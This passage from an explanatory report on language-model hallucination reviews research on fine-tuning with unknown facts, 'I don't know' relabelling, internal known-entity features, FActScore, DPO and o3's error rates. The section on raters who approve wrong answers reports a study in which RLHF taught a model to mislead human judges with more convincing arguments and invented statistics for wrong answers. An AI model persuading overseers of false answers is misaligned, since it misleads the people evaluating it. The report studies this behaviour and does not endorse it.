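The straight line explains 86% of the variation, and in it, learning an unknown fact hurts the score about as much as learning a known one helps. The line is only approximate at the extremes. For a fully memorised set of unknown facts, it predicts a score of 28.6%, but the model scored 25.8%.

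Early stopping takes little extra work, but it may be less effective on a real tuning set that mixes many tasks, since each task can have a different best stopping point. The researchers suggest filtering out the unknown examples instead. That requires testing the base model on every example, which took them more than 15 million model runs for short questions alone. Filtering long answers would be harder because each one can contain several facts.

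### Guessing, forgetting and leaking answers

This experiment addresses a different question from Schulman's hypothesis, although it is often taken as confirmation of it. Schulman claimed that a tuned model would guess when it lacked a fact. Gekhman and colleagues' models answered every question from the start, so tuning could not make them guess more often. The researchers measured a loss of accuracy on facts the model used to get right.

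A model that gets such a fact wrong after tuning may have forgotten it, or the weights may still contain it while the model writes something else. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination and leave it to future research to separate them. Their test on seven types of question that were absent from the tuning data gives some evidence about which is happening. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on these questions too, though by less (3.0 points in the formula, compared with 8.3 for types that were in the data). So training a model on where obscure places are can make it worse at naming who founded a company. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned to answer without any basis, though general damage to the weights would produce a similar result.

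*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a third possibility, from work by Sun and colleagues earlier that year. After a model learned a new fact, the words of the answer became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that had just learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County might then say that other places are there too. If this effect causes much of the damage, many of the new wrong answers should be names from the tuning set, which a researcher could count.

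The 2025 paper also criticises the earlier experiments for mixing types of knowledge in the same tuning set and for testing mainly short questions. Its own experiments separate the types and cover more tasks. Mixing is a limitation of Gekhman and colleagues' tuning sets, which combine birthplaces, record labels and capitals, because one type of fact might cause most of the harm.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and they trained it for 50 epochs, far longer than a developer would need for good results. They marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference. When they read 100 of the answers marked wrong, 90 were actually wrong, and the other ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. That grading error is too small to explain a drop from 95.6% to 55.8%.

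Other groups, including two cited by Gekhman and colleagues, got compatible results with different methods. Ghosal and colleagues found that models tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models tuned on little-known ones. Ren and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and much shorter training. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 models applied the same idea by keeping their tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

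### Falling back on a blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested something closer to Schulman's claim. They asked what a tuned model does when it has no useful information about the answer to a question. They hypothesized that it falls back on a "blind guess", and that the unfamiliar examples in its tuning data determine that guess.

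The model can lower its training loss on a familiar example by connecting the question to a fact already in its weights. If the example is unfamiliar, there is no such fact and memorising the answer is slow, but the model can still lower its loss by learning which replies are common among unfamiliar examples. As in the earlier example with two candidate dates, the loss from blind guessing is lowest when the probability of each reply matches how often it occurs in the unfamiliar examples, whatever the question.

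Suppose the unfamiliar examples in a tuning set are all questions about obscure people's birthdays. If every example gives the real date, a model that doesn't know the dates does best by guessing one at random and giving "I don't know" a probability of zero. If a developer replaces all the dates with "I don't know", the model does best by always answering "I don't know". If the developer replaces half of them, the model should abstain about half the time and invent a date the other half.

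Kang and colleagues first checked this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using the base model Llama 2 7B. In one tuning set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were spread evenly for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. Both tuned models favoured the correct option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model tuned on the first set moved towards 25% for each option, and the other moved towards 50% each for B and C. A lack of information can't explain a preference for B and C, so that preference must have come from the tuning data.

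#### Which examples to relabel

The next experiment used trivia questions with short answers. The researchers measured familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They then tuned three versions of the model on the same questions:

- With real answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the reply to unfamiliar questions, it answered familiar test questions mostly correctly and abstained more often on unfamiliar ones.
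- With the same number of "I don't know" replies assigned at random, its behaviour did not depend on how familiar a question was.

The random version is the important control because it shows that including many abstentions in the tuning data is not enough to teach a model when to abstain. It also supports the other half of Schulman's hypothesis, since a model that abstains regardless of familiarity abstains on some questions it could answer.

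Schulman thought imitation could teach a model to express uncertainty, but that only reinforcement learning could teach it when to do so. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that imitation can teach this too, at least partly, provided the labels match what that particular model knows. In their tests, reinforcement learning also taught models to abstain on unfamiliar questions if the rewards made abstaining better than guessing.

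The same problem affects reward models. Kang and colleagues trained several to predict whether an answer is correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the models increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. When all of them were incorrect, the models increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as incorrect. A reward model that overrates unfamiliar answers could reward invented details in later tuning, so the researchers recommend making reward models err toward scores that are too low.

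#### What relabelling costs

Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling too, on a tuning set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. They reported how many test questions each model answered and how many of those answers were right, which is enough to calculate the rates below.

| Replies to the unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
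| Real answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling cut the error rate by almost 35 points and accuracy by almost 7. Abstaining on a random 41.3% of questions would have lowered accuracy to about 25%, so the model's abstentions were clearly selective, but they included some questions it could have answered. The rates are close to those of tuned version A in the invented comparison near the start of this report.

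Relabelling also removed most of the harm from long training. After 50 epochs, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, the same as when training was stopped early. The relabelled examples trained it to repeat one short reply instead of memorising new facts.

These labels apply only to the model used to make them, as it was at the time. A larger base model would correctly answer some of the questions in the "I don't know" group, and tuning it on the old labels would teach it to withhold those answers. A developer would need to sort the examples again for each new base model, which is expensive. Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues also tested this method on questions with a single short answer, whereas in a long reply the model has to decide separately whether to state each detail.

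### Directions for known and unknown names

Relabelling can work only if the model's internal state differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions before it answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models, which come in base and chat versions.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal state at that point. To make these numbers readable, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

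state ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + constant

Most strengths are zero for any given token. The directions with nonzero strengths often correspond to something a person can recognise, like a topic or a sentiment.

Ferrando and colleagues collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the base model for facts about each. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between. For each direction, they then calculated a separation score:

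score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A direction would score 1 if it were active on every known name and no unknown one. For directions that mark unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. The researchers ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four kinds of name, so that one that worked well only for basketball players would not rank first.

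The best directions were in the middle layers of the network, and they worked across all four kinds. One was active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another was active on "Michael Joordan", an invented player named Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, and the directions for unknown names were active more often on these, as expected.

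#### Changing the signal

A direction that goes along with unfamiliar names might still have no influence on the answer. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's state while it was running:

new state = old state + α × direction

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost all of them, while adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the "known" direction was added. The "unknown" direction could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player.

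The researchers then altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than the effect of adding a direction, because it shows that the model normally uses this signal when it refuses. The added directions were about twice the size of the state itself, and a push that strong might produce behaviour that never occurs naturally. The researchers compared them with random directions of the same strength.

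The dictionary of directions came from the base model, which had no training in refusing. Google's tuning of Gemma 2 included examples of refusals, intended to reduce hallucination. It appears that pretraining produced the distinction between known and unknown names, and that tuning connected it to a reply. This fits OpenAI's estimate that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities a model already has. It would also explain why relabelled examples can change a model's behaviour so quickly, since tuning would only need to connect an existing signal to a new reply.

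The signal also affects recall. In Gemma, some attention heads (parts of the network that move information from one token to another) carry facts from a person's name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads draw less on unknown names than on known ones. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to a famous name, the heads drew less on that name too.

Asking the model directly was less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the directions changed the answer only slightly. A model can evidently have a usable internal signal and still report unreliably on what it knows.

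Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the effects on refusals were weaker than in the 2B model. All three models are small compared with commercial chatbots. The effect may be weaker at 9B because larger models spread the signal over more directions, or because the method is worse at finding it in them.

They also looked for a sign that a particular answer would be wrong, using an earlier model, the chat version of Gemma 2B. The best direction they found is active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. A developer who used this signal to block false answers would miss many of them and block some correct ones.

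### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Models learn their own strategies during training, and developers don't understand most of them, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). That year, Anthropic's researchers examined the strategy behind "I don't know" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. They broke its internal activity into features, as Ferrando and colleagues had done, and graphed how the features raised or lowered each other's activity as the model produced a particular word.

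Researchers asked Haiku which sport is played by Michael Batkin, whose name matches no sports figure the model has information about. When the question was plain text to continue, not marked as a conversation, Haiku wrote that the sport was pickleball. When they asked the assistant, which has the same weights, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a player. Tuning had evidently taught the model to say it doesn't know when acting as the assistant, but left the base model's way of continuing text in place.

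In the graph for the apology, features related to sport promote naming a sport, and a competing group of "can't answer" features promotes apologising. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant strengthen the "can't answer" group, so the model declines by default and answers only if something suppresses that default. Another group of features, for unfamiliar names, also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

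For Michael Jordan, the model replies "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The name Batkin doesn't trigger this suppression, so the "can't answer" group stays on, as it is by default.

To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

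However, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had interesting effects only when they were very large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

The mechanism depends on recognising a name, so it can fail when a model recognises the name but lacks the fact requested. Anthropic's researchers found such a case when they asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their team, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

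| Question about | Name familiar? | Unmodified reply | Change made | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Basketball | Weakened "known answer" features | Sometimes an uncertain reply |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | Declined | Strengthened "known answer" features | A made-up sport |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No | Declined | Strengthened "known answer" features | A made-up answer |
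| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | A real paper by other people | Weakened "known answer" features | Declined |

Some of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, more weakly than for Jordan but apparently still strongly enough to suppress the "can't answer" group. Once the model had started to answer, a famous paper in Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess. The last row of the table is the best evidence for this explanation, because weakening the "known answer" features restored the refusal.

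This is another reason for false citations, besides a network's limited capacity. A larger network may get more titles right, but it will also recognise more authors' names, so it may answer questions about more people instead of declining. Whether it invents more or fewer papers overall depends on which effect is larger. In tests by Smith, Shock and colleagues, larger models gave better references, which suggests that capacity mattered more there, although the prompts discouraged refusals.

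DeepSeek-V3 may have invented dates for Adam Kalai's birthday for the same reason, since his name appears on many research papers but his birthday is probably rare in training text. The model's weights are public, so researchers could check whether the question activates its features for familiar names.

Anthropic's account is based on a few prompts in one model. Ferrando and colleagues' method would have missed many cases like Karpathy's, because they excluded every name about which the model got exactly one fact right. Those names are the most likely to be familiar to the model while most of the facts about them are missing.

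Tuning examples could target this error directly. If a developer writes "I don't know" only for questions about invented or obscure people, the model can fit those examples using the name alone. Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues chose their examples by testing whether the base model could answer each question, so their tuning sets could include questions about famous people whose birthplace or spouse the model didn't know. A useful next test would compare the two ways of choosing examples on questions of that kind.

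## Biographies written by preference-tuned models

Researchers often use biographies to test how preference tuning affects false statements. A biography contains dozens of dates, posts and prizes, and the model can state or leave out each one, whereas a model answering a question about Michael Batkin's sport has only one fact to state or withhold. Biographies are also fairly easy to check, because Wikipedia covers many people in detail and few of the facts are matters of opinion.

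### Splitting a text into claims

The usual measure is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). They asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. They then split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each and checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score of a text is

supported claims ÷ all claims

and a model's score is the average over all the biographies it didn't decline to write.

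Suppose a model writes that the (invented) composer Marta Lind, born in Oslo in 1931, won the Nordic Prize in 1960. That sentence contains four claims:

- Lind was born in Oslo.
- Lind was born in 1931.
- Lind won the Nordic Prize.
- Lind won it in 1960.

If Lind won the prize in 1962, three of the four claims are true and the score is 75%. Another model writes the same sentence and adds six claims about Lind's teachers and later posts, of which three are true. Its biography has six true claims and four false ones, so it scores 60%. The longer biography has twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones.

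The percentage alone can hide such differences. Vicuna 7B and Alpaca 7B, two tuned versions of the same base model, both scored around 40%. But Vicuna wrote about 46 claims per biography and Alpaca about 17, so Vicuna's biographies averaged roughly 27 unsupported claims and Alpaca's roughly 10.

ChatGPT's score was 58% overall, but ranged from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. For every system tested, claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that basic facts such as nationality come early and are common in training text, and that early errors lead to later ones. Tuning that only makes biographies longer could therefore lower the score without changing the information stored in the model.

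Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so most later studies use an automated version, in which a language model compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human averages but were less reliable on individual claims. A claim marked "unsupported" isn't always false. When the researchers re-examined 30 unsupported claims from a search-based chatbot, they found that annotators had mislabeled three, including a true claim that appeared on a different Wikipedia page. The score doesn't account for omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

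### What DPO does with a preferred biography

Many of the experiments on biographies use DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It works as follows:

1. A model, usually one that has been through supervised fine-tuning, writes two biographies of the same person.
2. A person or a program marks one of them as better.
3. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and calculates how much more or less probable each biography has become since training began.
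4. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred biography more probable relative to the rejected one.

The loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β × [ln(P(preferred) ÷ P_ref(preferred)) − ln(P(rejected) ÷ P_ref(rejected))])

where P is the current model's probability for the whole text, P_ref is the reference's, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

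At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred biography and halves that of the rejected one, with a β of 0.5, σ rises to 2/3 and the loss falls to 0.41. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. DPO therefore makes its largest updates on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

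The loss comes from the earlier formula for the best RLHF solution. Solving that formula for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(tuned probability ÷ reference probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for both biographies, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model.

The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of two texts and a label saying which one is better, with no term for truth. If a rater prefers a biography that wrongly dates Lind's prize to 1960, DPO makes that text more probable, just as it would if the date were correct. DPO also treats each text as a whole, so the update favours false claims in the preferred biography and works against true claims in the rejected one.

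### Longer answers with more false claims

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 2 70B with a standard pipeline. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then applied DPO, for which the fine-tuned model rated sets of its own responses on how well they followed the instructions. Finally, they used an automated FActScore to check biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues had used.

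| Version of Llama 2 70B | FActScore | True claims per biography | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Supervised, then DPO for following instructions | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO for truth | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| FLAME (both stages changed) | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
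| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own tuned version | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 5.8 true claims and 13.3 false ones per biography, and ordinary DPO added another 3.5 true and 8.2 false. At both stages, about 30% of the net additions were true, compared with 53% of the base model's claims. This is consistent with the tuned models going further into details they knew less well. Lin and colleagues also attribute part of the decline in accuracy at the supervised stage to unfamiliar facts in the human-written answers.

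The comparison with the base model is loose, because the examples in its prompt influence how much it writes. The comparison between the supervised model and the DPO model doesn't have this problem, and it shows that DPO made biographies 22% longer on average. DPO also made the model much better at what the preferences rewarded. On Alpaca Eval, a general test of instruction-following judged by GPT-4, the DPO model's answers won 73% of comparisons with the supervised model's.

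On two other sets of factual questions, ordinary DPO also increased the number of false claims per answer, from 29.0 to 34.6 on one and from 25.8 to 26.8 on the other. But on the first set, the share of claims that were true rose slightly, from 38.6% to 41.6%, so whether DPO made the model more factual there depends on which measure is used.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

The preferences in that experiment came from a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how RLHF affects human judges. They first trained the base version of Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories and articles by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They then trained it further with RLHF, using a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots.

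The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers. Each judge saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. After RLHF, the judges' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the judges accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before and 70.2% after. With a reward model trained on human evaluations of this task, this rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

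The model had made up evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and one included invented statistics that convinced a judge. A reward model that gives high scores to smooth arguments for wrong answers is enough to cause this, without any intention to deceive.

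In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead. It became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled the judges far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem.

These questions are about a supplied passage, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model recalls a false date. The passages were also long, about 5,000 tokens, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. But raters of biographies face a similar difficulty. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues note in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check a single biography. A rater who spends one minute on it can judge little more than whether it reads well.

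### Ranking biographies by truth

Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by using programs to choose the preferred biography in each pair. They started with the base versions of Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B and sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people. This gave up to 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in all. They trained the models on all the sampled biographies, then applied DPO to the pairs.

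The researchers ranked the biographies in two ways. The first used FActScore, with Wikipedia as the reference. The second needed no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times. Each claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one, and the researchers preferred the biography with the higher average score.

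The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on 59 other people. Meta built the chat version from the same base model with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on its own biographies | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| The same, then DPO ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| The same, then DPO ranked by the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |
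| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then DPO ranked by Wikipedia | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1% |

The share of false claims was 25.2% for Llama 2 Chat and 10.5% for DPO ranked by Wikipedia, a reduction of 58%. This is the study's best-known result, but it compares two separately tuned models, and Llama 2 Chat has to handle every kind of request while the other was trained only to write biographies. The last two rows are a fairer before-and-after test. Applying the same method to Llama 2 Chat itself reduced the share of false claims by a third and slightly increased the number of true claims. On medical questions, the reduction relative to Llama 2 Chat was 40%.

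The confidence ranking, by contrast, mostly made the model leave things out, removing three false claims per biography and about one true one. This may be because of how it scores claims. If 16 of the 20 answers say that Ma was born in Paris, the birthplace claim scores 80% even in a biography that says Berlin. The ranking therefore favours subjects on which the model is confident, whether or not the biography gives the model's most common answer. Even so, it raised accuracy by more than 14 points without any outside information about which claims were true.

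Human checkers confirmed the gain from the Wikipedia ranking, rating 58% of Llama 1's claims as correct before DPO and 85% after. The style became plainer, and GPT-4 rated the biographies as less conversational in most comparisons. Some biographies also listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

Absolute scores from different studies are hard to compare. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 74.8% in Tian and colleagues' study, but Kang, Ni and Yao measured 36.8% for the same model in *EVER* (2023), using the 183 people from the original FActScore test. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people and asked for short biographies, and both choices should raise the score.

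#### True biographies that made a model worse

Training a model to prefer more accurate biographies can make the ones it writes less accurate. Lin and colleagues raised the FActScore of the base version of Llama 2 7B from 39.1% to 55.4% by letting it consult retrieved documents. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote without the documents. Its score fell to 23.5%, and it made fewer true claims and many more false ones than the base model.

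When the model wrote both biographies in each pair from memory and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, the score rose to 41.6%. The retrieved documents had probably lowered the score because they contained facts the model lacked, as in supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

For the 70B model, Lin and colleagues therefore used the base model's own answers to factual instructions in the supervised stage. In the DPO stage, they combined ordinary preference pairs with pairs ranked by truth, which a program judged against retrieved documents. The resulting model, FLAME, produced 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more true ones per biography than the ordinary pipeline. It also did slightly better on Alpaca Eval, winning 51.2% of comparisons.

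Tuning the ordinary supervised model with DPO on truth preferences alone produced the fewest false claims of any 70B version tuned with DPO, but the resulting model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the one tuned to follow instructions. Its biographies were also about 5% shorter than the supervised model's. For a little-known actress, Marianne McAndrew, FLAME avoided errors by giving less detail, which is the equivalent of "I don't know" in a long text.

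### Correcting the preferences in a general data set

Most preference data cover all kinds of requests, not only biographies. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such data with a method called F-DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini label every response in a public collection of preference pairs as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model add two or three errors to correct answers, which produced more pairs whose responses clearly differed in accuracy. The final set had 45,000 pairs.

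F-DPO makes two changes to ordinary DPO. If the preferred response contains hallucinations and the rejected one doesn't, it swaps them. When only the rejected response contains hallucinations, it also subtracts a large number, usually 100, from the bracket in the DPO loss. With a β of 0.1, this keeps the weight on the update close to 1 for these pairs, whereas in ordinary DPO it starts at 1/2 and falls as the model learns.

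The seven "base models" in this study had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the results show what further preference tuning does to a finished assistant. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality on held-out prompts from the same collection.

| Starting model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
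| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO increased the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven and improved on the starting model in all but Gemma-2-2B. For Qwen3-8B, swapping the misordered pairs alone reduced the rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while adding the extra term alone reduced it to 15.0%.

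The fall in Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4% probably comes more from generally better answers than from fewer invented facts. The original model seems to have answered many of the prompts badly. In a separate test of helpfulness, GPT-4o-mini also rated 49.2% of its answers to these prompts as inadequate, and F-DPO reduced that to 12.4%. On Alpaca Eval, where Qwen3-8B's original hallucination rate was only 1.7%, F-DPO raised the rate to 3.0% and slightly lowered helpfulness. Helpfulness on the study's own prompts rose for all seven models. Chaduvula and colleagues describe the tuned Qwen2.5-14B's answers on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise.

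Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. Its labelling instructions counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. When grading, it gave one answer a factuality score of 1 because the answer encouraged the user to break into encrypted systems, and it gave a refusal a 9. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests. Its scores still agreed fairly well with human annotations on a sample (correlation 0.8). *Mask-DPO* (2025) describes a partial safeguard, which is to grade the tuned model with FActScore as well as with the program that labelled the training data.

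### Rewarding detail as well as truth

If a developer ranks answers only by the share of true claims, the preferred answers tend to be short, because removing a false statement shortens a text. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that DPO training on such preferences could make a model's answers much shorter. They therefore used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

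They also trained a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer instead of pairs:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if better than the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of true claims and T is the total number of claims. An automated checker with web search counted both, and a language model made the comparison in the last term. The researchers added this term after one model, when asked who Leon Wildes was, wrote one sentence about the immigration lawyer and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

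The value of λ determines how many false claims the reward will accept in exchange for more detail. Take an answer with nine claims, all true, and another with 30 true claims and ten false ones, and leave out the last term. With a λ of 0.1, the short answer scores 1.13 and the long one 1.08. With a λ of 0.2, the scores are 1.36 and 1.42, and training would favour the answer with ten false claims. (Both values of λ are invented.)

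Across six sets of questions that call for long answers, including biographies, this training lowered the share of false claims by 23.1 percentage points on average. The answers contained 23% more true claims, and a language model rated them at least as helpful overall as the original model's. Accuracy and detail can therefore improve together, at least when training starts from that model. Training and testing checked claims by the same basic method, though with different implementations, so human checking would make the result more convincing.

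In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found a different problem in short answers. They gave a model further pretraining on texts about a set of stories, then asked it about the stories without supplying them. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was a correct reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. But about two thirds of the model's own answers had the facts right and differed only in style, so ordinary DPO trained the model against correct facts and didn't improve accuracy.

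To fix this, they reversed the pairs in which the model's answer was correct and gave them less weight. If a third of the model's answers are wrong, the reversed pairs get half the weight of the others. The pressure towards the style of the reference answers then cancels out at the start of training (1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0), while the difference in facts remains. This change improved accuracy, so a data set can teach a model style instead of facts even when every preferred answer is true.

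### The same model with different preferences

The most informative comparisons keep the starting model and training method the same and change only the preferences. When Llama 2 70B was tuned with DPO, it made 35.0 false claims per biography if the preferences were for following instructions and 23.9 if they were for truth. The supervised model that both versions started from made 26.8. The result of Wen and colleagues' experiment also reversed when they rewarded correct answers instead of approval. Whether preference tuning makes false statements more or less common depends on the preferences, and ordinary ones often reward longer and more convincing answers that nobody has checked.

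Besides ranking true texts above false ones, good preference pairs need a preferred text that the model can produce from what it already knows, and the two texts shouldn't differ consistently in length or style. The model could not have written the biographies based on retrieved documents from its own knowledge alone, and the texts in Yamamoto and Kawahara's original pairs differed consistently in length or style.

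These experiments show less clearly whether tuned models are more accurate than base models. Truth-ranked DPO raised the 7B base model's score from 39.1% to 41.6%, but no tuned 70B version in the table reached the base model's 53.1%. FLAME wrote almost twice as many claims as the base model, so its lower score could reflect length alone. A researcher could settle this by choosing the same 20 facts about each person in advance and recording whether each model gets them right, gets them wrong or leaves them out. This would also show whether a model has corrected a false date or stopped mentioning it.

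## OpenAI's o3 and reinforcement learning for reasoning

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI announced two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI trains its own with large-scale reinforcement learning. In the models' system card (a safety report), OpenAI (2025) compared them with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. On PersonQA, o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions, o4-mini to 48%, and o1 to 16%.

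The table adds the accuracy figures and two later OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA. "Neither" is the remainder, presumably mostly abstentions.

| Model | PersonQA: right | Wrong | Neither | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |
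| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | – | – | – | 16% | 21% | 63% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more right answers and more wrong ones. The PersonQA results fit this. o3 was right on 12 percentage points more of the questions than o1, and wrong on 17 points more. About 41% of the net additional answers were therefore right, compared with 75% of the answers o1 gave. It looks as if o1 declined many of the questions it was less likely to get right, and o3 answered them. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do poorly because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. OpenAI did not explain why o3 answers more often, and said that more research was needed.

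PersonQA is an internal test, and the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI seemed to have shared no other details about it. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 was trained with it too. GPT-4o is a chat model without this kind of reasoning training, and its 2024 error rate on SimpleQA was higher than o1's or o3's.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5 was right as often as o3 and wrong 7 points less often, which only brings it back to o1's error rate.

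### Why guessing pays

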